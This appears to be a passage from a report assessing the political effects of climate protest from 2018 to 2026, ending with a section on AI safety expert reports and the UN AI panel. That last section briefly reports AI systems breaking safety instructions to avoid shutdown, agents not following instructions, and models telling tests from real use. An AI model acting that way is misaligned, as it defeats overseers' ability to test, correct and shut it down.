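He found that exposure to strikes raised the Green vote, and that repeated exposure raised it further. The Commons Library puts the increase at 2 to 2.5 percentage points. This estimate is larger than Fabel's partly because it compares areas with any strike to areas with none, while Fabel's compares counties with more and fewer strikers. The method assumes that areas with and without strikes would otherwise have moved towards the Greens at the same rate. That may not be true, because university towns were especially likely to have a strike and may also have been moving towards the Greens faster.

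These results depend on having a Green party that can win seats. Germany's proportional voting system turns a small gain in votes into extra seats, but the same gain in Britain or the United States would usually add none.

### What politicians said

Politicians also responded, mostly in ways that were easy for them. *Does protest influence political speech?* (Barrie, Fleming and Rowan, 2023) examined about 2.4 million tweets by 553 British MPs and about 150,000 parliamentary speech records from 2017 to 2019. MPs talked more about the climate after protests in their own constituencies, but only online. This may be because MPs can tweet at any time, while party leaders largely decide what the House of Commons debates.

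Fabel's team similarly found that in Germany, when participation in a constituency was one standard deviation higher, the share of its MP's tweets about the climate rose by 0.4 percentage points. Green MPs responded more than twice as strongly as the others, so much of the extra talk came from politicians who already agreed with the strikers. Local newspapers also printed about 9% more climate articles, which helped the strikers reach people outside their families.

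Most research on climate activism stops at intermediate results like these. *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, a 2025 review, covered 50 studies, mostly from the United States and Western Europe. According to the Commons Library's summary, very few checked whether an effect lasted, and too few compared one tactic with another. The summary's conclusion that climate activism "generally works" is reasonable for opinion and media coverage, but the evidence on policy and emissions is too thin to support it. Studies that find an effect are also easier to publish, so a literature review may make activism look more successful than it was.

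### How Britain adopted net zero

Britain's net-zero law is the achievement that campaigners most often cite, and its stages are well documented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 April 2018 | Claire Perry, the energy minister, says the government will ask the Committee on Climate Change to review the 2050 target after the IPCC reports |
| 8 October 2018 | The IPCC publishes its report on 1.5°C |
| 15 October 2018 | The British, Scottish and Welsh governments formally ask the committee for advice |
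| 31 October 2018 | Extinction Rebellion declares its rebellion |
| 15 February 2019 | Pupils hold the first strike across Britain |
| 15 April 2019 | Extinction Rebellion begins occupying sites in central London |
| 1 May 2019 | The House of Commons declares a climate emergency |
| 2 May 2019 | The committee recommends net zero by 2050 |
| 12 June 2019 | The government puts the new target before Parliament |
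| 24 June 2019 | The Commons approves it without a vote |
| 27 June 2019 | The new target becomes law |

The Paris Agreement led the UK government to ask the Committee on Climate Change for advice on net zero. It made the request two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's public launch, and had promised to do so four months before Thunberg began her protest outside the Swedish parliament. The committee had already begun work when the blockades started, and its recommendation followed closely from the IPCC's scenarios. It estimated that net zero would cost 1 to 2% of national income in 2050, the same range that Parliament had accepted in 2008 for an 80% cut in emissions. The legal change was also simple, because the Climate Change Act allowed ministers to amend the target by a short order, without a new bill.

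Protest probably helped most after 2 May. Philip Hammond, the finance minister, warned that net zero would cost more than £1 trillion. A government can easily spend a year studying such an objection, but this government acted in less than six weeks. Concern about the environment was at a record high in the polls, and no large party wanted to oppose the target. But Theresa May also had reason to hurry because she had announced her resignation as prime minister on 24 May and wanted a legacy other than her failed Brexit deal.

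Parliament would probably have adopted the target later even without the protests. MPs had passed the original Act almost unanimously, and Boris Johnson, who replaced May that July, also supported net zero. The protests may have brought the decision forward by some months and made it harder to attack.

Extinction Rebellion got little of what it had demanded. The climate emergency motion came from the Labour opposition and did not bind the government. The law set a net-zero date of 2050, not the 2025 that the group had demanded. Six parliamentary committees did set up a citizens' assembly of 108 people, which met in 2020, but they asked it how Britain should reach net zero by 2050, so its members could not choose an earlier date. The government was also free to ignore the assembly's advice.

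### Germany's climate law and the constitutional court

In Germany, too, the government had made its plans before the strikes. The coalition agreement of March 2018 promised a law to ensure the country met its 2030 climate target, set in 2010, of cutting emissions 55% from 1990 levels. Ministers then argued over the law for more than a year. They agreed the main points on 20 September 2019, while up to 1.4 million people, by the organisers' count, demonstrated across the country. The package included a carbon price for transport and heating fuels, starting at 10 euros a tonne.

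The strikers considered this far too low. In December the government raised the starting price to 25 euros because it needed the approval of the upper house, which represents the states. The Greens shared power in many states and bargained for the increase. Most of those state governments had taken office before the strikes began, so the votes the Greens gained in 2019 do not explain their power in the upper house. But the strikes probably strengthened their bargaining position, since the governing parties had just lost many voters to the Greens.

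The Federal Constitutional Court then ruled that the new law was partly unconstitutional, in a decision published in April 2021. The complainants included Luisa Neubauer, the best-known German school-strike organiser, and environmental groups supported several of the cases. The court objected that the law said too little about cuts after 2030. It relied on an estimate by the government's environmental advisers that Germany's share of the IPCC's global carbon budget was 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. The court reasoned that the law would let Germany use up most of this by 2030, and that later generations would have to accept drastic limits on their freedom as a result.

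Clean Energy Wire credits Fridays for Future with a major impact on the court, and The Loop's *Five years of Fridays for Future* lists the ruling as part of what followed the protests. But the ruling could have followed the protests without being influenced by them, and it rests on the constitution and on scientific estimates. Neubauer's part in the case is a better reason to give the movement some credit, though she acted as a litigant, with lawyers and experts, and other complainants had sued before the school strikes spread.

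The government's response is easier to connect to public pressure. Within two weeks of the ruling's publication, ministers approved a stricter law that required a 65% cut in emissions by 2030 and net zero by 2045. A federal election was five months away, and the Greens were leading some polls.

### The European Green Deal and the Inflation Reduction Act

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, recommended net zero by 2050 in November 2018, when the school strikes were just beginning to spread. In the European election the following May, Green parties and their allies increased their seats from 50 to 74. Ursula von der Leyen then needed Parliament's approval to become president of the Commission. She promised a European Green Deal, a programme of climate laws covering most of the economy, and was approved in July with only nine votes more than she needed.

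The Greens voted against Ursula von der Leyen, but she also needed votes from socialists and liberals, who had seen how many voters cared about the climate. In 2021 the EU adopted a binding climate law requiring net zero emissions by 2050 and a 55% cut from 1990 levels by 2030. The 2050 date came from officials, but the election helped make climate policy the new Commission's main project. If the strikes caused even part of the Green gains that Fabel and Valentim measured, the strikes contributed to that change in priorities.

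In the United States the movement worked through the Democratic Party. The Sunrise Movement gave Joe Biden's climate plan a failing grade in 2019. After Biden defeated Bernie Sanders for the nomination in 2020, he invited Varshini Prakash, a founder of Sunrise, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to join a group that advised him on climate policy. He then raised his proposed climate spending from $1.7 trillion over ten years to $2 trillion over four. This is good evidence that activists changed his programme, although he also wanted to win over Sanders's voters and respond to the pandemic recession.

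They had much less influence over the law that Congress eventually passed. Democrats held 50 Senate seats, so any one of their senators could block the bill. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state that Biden had lost heavily, rejected a programme to reward utilities for using clean power, then rejected the whole bill in December 2021. Activists protested at his houseboat and surrounded his car, with no visible effect. He agreed to a smaller bill in July 2022 after private talks with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. The Inflation Reduction Act provided about $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly in tax credits, and tied new leases for wind farms to new leases for oil and gas.

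The movement helped put a large climate programme on the Democrats' agenda, but Senator Joe Manchin, over whom it had no leverage, decided which parts became law. In 2022 several research groups expected the Inflation Reduction Act to help cut American emissions to about 40% below 2005 levels by 2030, compared with about 30% without it. Congress repealed many of the Act's tax credits in 2025, so it will cut emissions by less than those groups expected.

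### Emissions

Global emissions have not fallen since the strikes began. The Global Carbon Project, an international network of researchers, estimated in November 2025 that fossil fuels and cement would release a record of about 38.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, up from about 37 billion in 2018. Including deforestation and other changes in land use, the total was about 42 billion tonnes, much the same as the IPCC's figure for 2018. In practice, emissions can no longer fall by 2030 as far as they do in the IPCC's scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C.

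UNEP estimated that total greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 were equivalent to 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. It projected about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under existing policies, and somewhat less if governments keep their pledges.

These totals do not prove that the protests failed, because emissions might have risen faster without them. A success in one country would not show up in the totals either. Britain produces less than 1% of the world's emissions, so even if the protests had brought its net-zero law forward by several years, nobody could detect the difference in the global figure. The pandemic also makes comparisons harder, because it cut fossil-fuel emissions by about 5% in 2020 for reasons unrelated to climate policy.

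*Climate Activism Favors Pro-environmental Consumption* (Marini and Nocito, 2025) is one of the few studies of this wave to measure anything close to emissions. It used data on 10 million second-hand car sales in Italy and, like Fabel's team, relied on rain to separate the effect of a rally from differences between towns. People bought fewer second-hand cars after well-attended strikes, and the cars they did buy emitted less carbon dioxide on average. But lower sales do not necessarily mean lower emissions, because an unsold car may stay in use with its owner or be sold elsewhere. Valentim found no effect on environmentally friendly behaviour other than voting.

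Cheaper technology has done more to improve the outlook than any measured effect of protest. The cost of electricity from new large solar farms fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, and batteries became cheaper at a similar rate. Solar panel prices have fallen by about a fifth each time cumulative production doubled, so governments that subsidised panels when they were expensive made them cheaper for everyone else. Germany did this from 2000, and Chinese factories then expanded enormously. Many countries now build solar farms mainly because they are the cheapest source of power.

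Campaigners deserve some of the credit for this, but most of that share belongs to an earlier generation. The German subsidies came from a government that included the Greens, a party that grew out of the environmental and anti-nuclear protests of the 1970s. Most of the fall in solar prices had happened by 2018. Britain had also cut coal from about 40% of its electricity in 2012 to about 5% in 2018, helped by a carbon price on power stations that few people had protested for. The strikers and Extinction Rebellion may have sped up the use of technology that was already becoming cheap, through laws such as Germany's and the Inflation Reduction Act. Nobody has produced a credible estimate of how many tonnes of emissions that saved.

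## Backlash, division and decline, 2020 to 2026

In March 2020 governments across Europe banned large gatherings, which the school strikes depended on. Fridays for Future moved its protests online. Its German organisers also began lobbying, according to Clean Energy Wire, and met Angela Merkel and Ursula von der Leyen to discuss recovery spending and farm subsidies. Within about a year of the largest climate protests in history, some of the people who had led them were lobbying politicians much as the Climate Action Network had at Kyoto.

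Only some of the protesters returned after the lockdowns, and smaller groups came to dominate the headlines. In *Seeking attention, provoking reactance*, the sociologist Bitschnau (2024) argues that the pandemic destroyed the older groups' momentum and made room for more radical ones. He was writing for the journal of a centre-right think tank and dislikes the radical groups, but his chronology is sound.

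### Groups that needed few people

In September 2021, supporters of a new British group, Insulate Britain, began sitting down on the M25, the motorway around London. They wanted the government to insulate all social housing by 2025 and every other home by 2030. The national roads company obtained injunctions, and in November a court jailed nine people for breaking one of them.

Many of the same people, including Extinction Rebellion co-founder Roger Hallam, launched Just Stop Oil in early 2022. Their one demand was an end to new licences for oil, gas and coal. They started by blocking oil depots, then chose targets that more people would notice. In October 2022 two supporters threw tomato soup over the glass protecting Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in the National Gallery.

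Germany's Last Generation grew out of a hunger strike before the 2021 election. The strikers demanded a public meeting with the three candidates for chancellor, who offered a private one after the vote. From January 2022, members glued themselves to roads, mainly in Berlin. The left-wing Berlin newspaper taz reported in *Prozess gegen Klimaaktivist:innen* that they also threw mashed potato at a glass-covered Monet, blocked airport runways and turned off valves on an oil pipeline. The group warned of the collapse of civilisation, but its demands in 2023 included a motorway speed limit and a cheap monthly train ticket. Some cities made deals with the group. It stopped its blockades in Hanover after the mayor publicly backed its call for a citizens' assembly in February 2023.

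These groups and others like them formed an alliance, the A22 Network, in April 2022. They could block a motorway with a handful of people, which suited a period when it was hard to draw large crowds. But these tactics also meant that most people encountered the climate movement as an obstruction, and could join it only by risking arrest.

### Disliked protesters and better-liked moderates

In a June 2023 German survey cited by Bitschnau, 85% of respondents opposed road blockades and 56% favoured harsher penalties. In YouGov's polling that year, about two-thirds of Britons had an unfavourable view of Just Stop Oil. But Ostarek and colleagues found that support for a moderate group rose after one of Just Stop Oil's most unpopular campaigns.

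From 7 to 11 November 2022, Just Stop Oil supporters stopped traffic on the M25 by climbing the gantries over it. Social Change Lab, a research group that knew the dates in advance, had YouGov survey 1,741 British adults just before the campaign and 1,415 of them again afterwards. It reported that the share who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth.

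The UN climate conference in Egypt began on 6 November and could have caused the same rise. The researchers reply that news of the conference should also have increased support for climate policies. That support did rise, but people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more likely to support the policies, and if anything slightly less. This makes it less likely that the link with Friends of the Earth simply reflects who followed climate news.

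The effect was small, though. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point went with 0.14 points more identification with Friends of the Earth. If those figures are on comparable scales, the rise the protest would explain is:

0.21 × 0.14 ≈ 0.03 points

Identification rose by 0.08 points in total, so the blockade would account for a little over a third of the rise. Asking about both groups in the same questionnaire may also have sharpened the contrast between them.

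There were also signs of polarisation. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with more support for climate policy among people who already felt close to Friends of the Earth, and with less support among those who felt distant from it. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people's overall views, but too weak to be sure of when they looked at how views changed during the campaign.

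The polls and the survey asked about different things, so their results are compatible. A driver delayed by protesters on the M25 can detest them and still think better of an organisation that sends petitions. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments by Nylund and colleagues that found part of this pattern. In the experiments, 178 Australian students and 511 British adults read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. Disruptive tactics could alienate people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that such tactics reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. Samples of this size could easily miss a small loss of support.

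Germany is harder to fit into this account. The research organisation More in Common found that support for the climate movement halved between 2021 and 2023, and Clean Energy Wire links this to the street blockades. The German and British results may differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. The German survey asked about "the climate movement", which includes Last Generation, so people angry about the blockades could reasonably have marked down the whole movement. The British survey asked about a moderate group by name. The German comparison also covers two years in which energy prices soared, while the British one covers about two weeks. The German figure therefore can't show how much damage the blockades did, but it suggests that moderates benefit from a radical flank only if the public can tell the two apart.

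Dislike of the activists may also affect people's willingness to bear a cost for climate action. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) found that activists' tactics and the way the media describe them are associated with people's opinions of the activists, and that these opinions are associated with that willingness. These are correlations, so the link may instead arise because people who already want to pay for climate action judge activists more kindly.

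Bitschnau's best argument is that the climate cause no longer lacked attention. Most Europeans already accepted that people were changing the climate, but disagreed about what to do and who should pay. Throwing soup at a painting starts an argument about museums, and after enough repetition it starts hardly any argument. Hamburg researchers writing in Climate Matters' *Study of the month* similarly advise activists to check regularly whether the public still considers a tactic legitimate. However, 92% of the British respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, a level of recognition that most charities never reach. The survey provides no evidence that this recognition made people want stronger policy.

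### Britain's new offences

The British government responded with two laws. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 let police restrict protests for being too noisy, raised the maximum penalty for blocking a road from a fine to prison, and set a maximum sentence of ten years for causing a public nuisance. After Insulate Britain's blockades, ministers tried to add more offences to the bill, but the House of Lords rejected them. Ministers brought them back in the Public Order Act 2023, which made it a crime for protesters to attach themselves to people, objects or buildings in a way that could cause serious disruption, or to interfere with roads, railways and other important infrastructure. It also let courts ban individuals from protesting.

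Protest caused these laws. Ministers named Extinction Rebellion and its successors when arguing for them, and the timing of the amendments matches that of the blockades. The laws soon affected other protesters too. Within a week of the 2023 Act becoming law, police used it to arrest members of the anti-monarchy group Republic as they unloaded placards for a protest at King Charles's coronation, then released them without charge. Ministers also lowered the threshold for "serious disruption" to anything "more than minor", but the High Court ruled in 2024 that they had no power to do this, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2025.

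The longest sentences came from the same M25 campaign that Ostarek and colleagues studied. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam to five years in prison and four others to four years each for conspiring to cause a public nuisance. They had taken part in an online call to recruit people to climb the motorway's gantries. The prosecution put the protests' cost to the police at over £1 million and their economic cost at about £765,000. That September the two women who had thrown soup at *Sunflowers* were sentenced to two years and 20 months respectively for about £10,000 of damage to the painting's frame.

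Sixteen activists appealed together, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal shortened six of their sentences and left the other ten unchanged, including those of the soup throwers. It cut Hallam's sentence to four years and those of the other M25 planners to between 30 months and three years. The court accepted the old principle in British protest cases that conscientious motives can make an offender less blameworthy, but held that they do not rule out a long sentence.

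Cases from this period were still reaching court in 2026. Two Just Stop Oil supporters, then aged 21 and 18, sprayed orange paint on an Oxford library in October 2023 and received suspended sentences almost three years later (Just Stop Oil, 2026). According to the group, the judge ruled out two of their possible defences before the trial and indicated that he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty.

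Extinction Rebellion had planned on many people accepting short periods in custody. Few students or parents can risk a four-year sentence, so the threat of one makes the movement more dependent on the small number of people who will.

### German prosecutors and an American jury

German prosecutors investigated Last Generation under a law aimed at organised crime. Section 129 of the criminal code makes it an offence to form or join an organisation whose purpose is to commit crimes, and gives police wide powers of surveillance. Prosecutors in Neuruppin, near Berlin, began investigating the group under it in December 2022, searched homes in several states and charged five members in May 2024. The alleged offences include attacks on a refinery and an oil pipeline, and the airport and museum protests, as finanzen.at's *Prozess* (2026) reports from the German news agency dpa.

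The courts have not agreed on how to treat these cases. A court in Potsdam accepted the Neuruppin charges in January 2026. It has been slow to set a trial date because cases with defendants in custody come first, according to Volksstimme's *Prozess gegen Letzte Generation nicht vor Ende 2026*. A court in Flensburg rejected similar charges, and Berlin's prosecutors, who dealt with most of the road blockades, had repeatedly declined to treat the group as a criminal organisation. Kühn (2026) reports in *Prozess gegen die Letzte Generation* that a Munich court is preparing to try seven people from March 2027.

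Carla Hinrichs, the group's former spokeswoman and one of the Munich defendants, told taz that a conviction could expose anyone who had ever given the group five euros to prosecution as a supporter. The prosecutors' stronger evidence concerns the pipeline and the airport, because closing valves and blocking runways are more serious than sitting in a road. In January 2026, a Berlin court upheld a 6,000-euro fine against Hinrichs for her part in the road blockades. According to junge Welt's *»Letzte Generation«-Sprecherin scheitert vor Gericht* (2026), the judge called her aims commendable but said that the blockades could not avert the climate crisis and that she could have used milder means. Hinrichs had by then distanced herself from the blockades.

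The heaviest blow in the United States was a lawsuit against Greenpeace by Energy Transfer, the company that built the Dakota Access pipeline, over the protests of 2016 and 2017. Greenpeace said it played only a small part in a campaign led by Indigenous people. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury found Greenpeace liable for defamation and other wrongs and awarded Energy Transfer more than $660 million. The judge later reduced the award to about $345 million, still many times what Greenpeace's American branch spends in a year. Greenpeace has contested the verdict.

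This case shows that a large, established organisation may have to pay for events in which thousands of other people took part, a cost of protest that opinion surveys would not measure. Its lawyers will consider that risk the next time a coalition asks for help.

### The backlash against climate policy

Governments also weakened climate policies in these years. Most of these reversals had more direct causes than the protests, although people who resented the blockades often resented the policies too.

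Germany's most bitter dispute was over boilers. A draft law leaked in early 2023 would have required almost every newly installed heating system to run on at least 65% renewable energy from 2024. Many homeowners expected to pay tens of thousands of euros for a heat pump, and the draft did not specify how much help they would get. The tabloid *Bild* campaigned against it for months. The far-right Alternative for Germany rose from about 15% in the polls to more than 20% that summer. In September parliament passed a weaker version that delayed the rule for most existing buildings, and the government that took office in 2025 promised to abolish the law.

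Last Generation was blocking roads in Berlin during the same months and may have worsened the mood, but it was not campaigning about boilers. The governing parties had agreed on the rule in 2021, and they brought it forward by a year to save gas after Russia invaded Ukraine. The war also raised the energy bills that made households so nervous about the rule. The school strikes are more plausibly responsible, though indirectly. If the studies by Fabel's and Valentim's teams are right that strikes won votes for the Greens, the strikes helped put into government the party whose minister wrote the law.

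The farm protests had several causes. Dutch farmers had been driving tractors to The Hague since 2019 over a court ruling on nitrogen, which was mainly about damage to nature reserves. German farmers blocked roads in the winter of 2023 to 2024 after the government announced it would end their diesel tax break. The government needed the money because the Constitutional Court had just barred it from moving 60 billion euros of unused pandemic borrowing into its climate fund. Farmers elsewhere complained about cheap Ukrainian imports, low prices and paperwork. The European Commission, with an election approaching, withdrew a bill to halve pesticide use and left a specific target for farm emissions out of its plans for 2040. Climate protesters seem to have had little or no role in any of this. The farmers used blockades, as climate protesters had, and got concessions within weeks.

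In Britain, the governing Conservatives unexpectedly held a seat in outer London in July 2023 by opposing a charge on polluting cars. Two months later, Rishi Sunak's government postponed the ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035 and softened its plans to phase out gas boilers. Sunak had also begun attacking Labour as the political wing of Just Stop Oil. Labour still won the 2024 election with a promise of no new oil and gas licences, which suggests that the attack did it little damage, and it restored the 2030 date. But the agreement between the parties on climate policy broke down. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which her party had voted for in 2008 and strengthened in 2019.

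The American reversals went furthest. In 2025 Congress repealed many of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits, and Donald Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement a second time, which it did in January 2026. That month he also ordered the country to leave the 1992 climate convention and the IPCC, which an earlier Republican administration had proposed. In February the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars.

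Party politics explains nearly all of this. Republican leaders had opposed limits on emissions since the 1990s, and Trump first announced that the US would leave the Paris Agreement in 2017, before Greta Thunberg or the Sunrise Movement made headlines. The tax credits paid for factories in many Republican districts, yet most of those districts' representatives voted to end them, partly to pay for tax cuts. A politer climate movement is unlikely to have changed the minds of representatives who would not defend jobs in their own districts.

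Opponents of climate projects now protest as well. Goh and Gordon (2025), in *Introducing Carnegie’s Revamped Climate Protest Tracker*, counted more than twice as many protests against climate measures in 2024 as in 2023, largely because of objections to clean-energy projects. Over a tenth of all protests in their database are for or against wind power. Some of the objectors are environmentalists worried about birds and whales. Levin and colleagues had advised in 2012 that climate policies should gain supporters over time, but a wind farm tends to lose them when it changes residents' views without lowering their energy bills.

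### Allies fall out

The new tactics also divided the movement. Luisa Neubauer of Fridays for Future said that more radical methods did not necessarily bring political change faster, and her organisation publicly rejected Last Generation's blockades. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the blockades "completely nutty".

Campaigners quarrelled with the Greens as well. In January 2023 police cleared thousands of protesters from around Lützerath, a village that the energy company RWE wanted to demolish to expand a coal mine. Green ministers had agreed to the demolition in exchange for ending coal power in the region by 2030, eight years earlier than planned. The ministers considered the deal a major success, but activists who had helped to elect them thought the village could have been saved and the coal left in the ground.

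The war in Gaza caused another split. In October 2023 the international account of Fridays for Future published posts accusing Western media of spreading propaganda for Israel, and the German branch disowned the posts. A few weeks later Thunberg gave a Palestinian speaker the microphone at a large climate march in Amsterdam, and a man climbed onto the stage to complain that he had come for a climate demonstration. Thunberg and others saw climate change and the treatment of Palestinians as parts of one injustice, but this meant that a movement that had asked people only to listen to the science was now also asking them to agree about a war.

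### Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil stop disrupting

Extinction Rebellion announced at the start of 2023 that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic and put "relationships over roadblocks". In April it held a four-day protest around Parliament with about 200 other organisations. It had hoped for 100,000 people and claimed more than 60,000. Nobody blocked the London Marathon, which ran past that weekend. In the same week, a single Just Stop Oil supporter made news around the world by climbing onto a snooker table with a packet of orange powder. The government ignored Extinction Rebellion's demands, and in July it announced that it would grant over 100 new North Sea licences.

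The extra publicity is not evidence that roadblocks would have done better, since the government had ignored those too.

Last Generation stopped gluing people to roads in early 2024 and dissolved a year later, leaving two successor groups. Just Stop Oil announced its end in March 2025 and held a last march in April. It declared victory because the new Labour government had adopted its demand for no new oil and gas licences. It can claim some credit for making the issue well known, but Labour had other reasons. In 2021 the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, had found no need for new oil and gas fields on a path to net zero, and North Sea production had been falling for two decades, so the promise was easier to make than it would have been in the 1990s. Just Stop Oil also had supporters in prison and others awaiting trial, which must have made it harder to recruit replacements.

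### The strikes in 2026

German turnout is the easiest to follow because Fridays for Future has usually published a national total for its main autumn strike. The organisers' figures are probably too high, but they show the trend.

| Year | People at the main autumn strike in Germany, by the organisers' count |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4 million |
| 2020 | 200,000 |
| 2021 | 620,000 |
| 2022 | 280,000 |
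| 2023 | 250,000 |
| 2024 | 75,000 |
| 2025 | 50,000 |
| 2026 | "Several tens of thousands" |

The 2025 figure comes from *L'écho d'un espoir*, an article in the online European magazine Le Taurillon, and the 2026 figure comes from the public radio station Deutschlandfunk (2026).

The pandemic explains the collapse in 2020 but not the later falls. Strike turnout recovered to nearly half its peak in 2021, two days before Germany's federal election. It then more than halved in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, and fell by 70% between 2023 and 2024, after the boiler dispute and the argument over Gaza. The new British penalties had no effect on German pupils, and German prosecutors were pursuing people who blocked roads and pipelines, not people who attended legal marches. Repression therefore explains the end of the blockades better than it explains the shrinking of the strikes.

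On 13 November 2026, during the UN conference in Antalya, Fridays for Future called strikes in more than 70 German towns. Police estimated the Berlin crowd at about 700, and most of the protesters were middle-aged, according to taz's *Weltklimakonferenz 2026* (2026). Even the lowest estimate for Berlin in September 2019 was 100,000. taz's *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen* (2026) reports 3,000 people in Hamburg, a turnout the organisers celebrated, and just over 200 in Bremen, down from 3,500 in 2023. The Bremen group had dissolved for a time between those two strikes.

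Climate protests did better in other countries. Organisers counted about 40,000 marchers in Amsterdam on 12 September 2026, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026). The police would not give a figure. The organisers' count was roughly half of the 85,000 claimed for 2023, but many times larger than anything in Germany. In Zurich, several thousand people turned out under the slogan "No 50-degree summers" after some quiet years. watson's *«Klimastreik is back»* quotes a participant whose flat had stayed at 28°C at night.

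The hot summer helps explain the Swiss revival, but Germany had a deadly summer too, and speakers in Hamburg reminded the crowd that heat had killed 16,000 people. The Amsterdam march may have drawn more people than the German strikes because a broad coalition organised it and held it on a Saturday in September, whereas the strikes took place on a cold Friday in November.

### How activists explain the decline

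Activists themselves give several reasons. In a 2023 article for Waging Nonviolence, the head of 350.org's European work blamed the pandemic and then the war, which both took over the news just as momentum was building. He also wrote that groups like Just Stop Oil had kept the climate on the front pages but had become the movement's only visible part, so politicians could easily portray everyone in it as an extremist. Other groups, he said, were working hard but in isolation from each other. He wanted to recruit people already suffering from climate change in Europe, such as farmers losing crops and pensioners unable to heat their homes. This is close to Skocpol's advice after 2010, but some of the farmers he hoped to recruit were about to blockade Brussels with tractors.

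Jonas, an 18-year-old in Fridays for Future, told Le Taurillon that many people think demonstrations achieve nothing, because politicians did not act after the big ones. One of the younger people at the Berlin strike said many had given up hope, and another said people had got used to climate change. Nicole Neumann, a teacher who organised the Bremen rally, used to go to climate marches with her pupils, but she said they now attended only separate "Gen Z" protests. She suspected they no longer believed peaceful protest works.

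Disappointment fits the figures better than the news coverage that activists complain about. By 2026 it was clear that the world would miss the strikers' 2030 target, and many young people seem to have already decided that protest had failed. But it is hard to tell whether people stay home for that reason or because rent and war seem more pressing. Le Taurillon states that 63% of Germans put climate protection ahead of economic growth in 2019 and only 14% did in 2025. It does not name the surveys, and a fall that steep may partly reflect a change in the question.

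Both activists Le Taurillon interviewed expect another wave. Alice Bell's observation that attention to the climate has surged about once a decade gives them some support. Goh and Gordon have also recorded more protests each year since their count began in 2022, though many are small and local. The Swiss organisers have announced further demonstrations for 2027.

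## AI safety's expert reports, 2023 to 2026

The IPCC was founded three years after the 1985 Villach conference, where scientists told governments to plan for warming. AI safety went from a public warning to a planned panel in just over two years. In May 2023 several hundred researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning about advanced AI, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI.

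### A one-sentence warning and a summit

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, wrote in the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems. The statement contained no evidence, probability or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could easily sign it. Two months earlier, an open letter had asked developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. None of the three company heads signed that letter, and no leading developer paused.

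The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited governments to a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Diplomats negotiated a declaration, which the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, approved. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but accepted no limits on these models. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test new models, and the governments at the summit commissioned Bengio to lead a report on the science.

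The agreement among governments did not last. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) compares what two American vice-presidents told these summits. Kamala Harris promised in 2023 to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In Paris in February 2025, J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration.

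### The International AI Safety Reports

Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and the full report in January 2025. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (DSIT, Britain's science ministry, 2024), gives the chair "ultimate responsibility" for the text. The 2025 report had 96 expert contributors. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, whose members could comment but had no veto.

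The 2025 report sorted the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as job losses. It said experts disagreed about whether people could lose control of AI systems, which some called implausible and others likely. It also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt useless rules if they act early but may act too late if they wait for proof.

The second report, by more than 100 experts, came out in February 2026. It found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes pre-release testing less reliable. Several developers had also added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. The United States had a nominee on the advisory panel for the first report but not for the second. Governments discussed the reports at the summits in Paris and New Delhi,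 but neither produced binding rules.

### The UN panel's first findings

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) for three years. An open call had drawn more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel. The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

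The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, according to its web page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and it found growing evidence that some do not. In laboratory tests, systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

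The panel was much less sure about the economy and drew no firm conclusion about jobs or productivity. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel left out military uses because the resolution that created it excludes them.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). They met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the panel's report was meant to inform. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals had sent written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Climate negotiators had faced the same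 difference in priorities in the 1990s, when developing countries treated warming as a development issue as well as a technical one.

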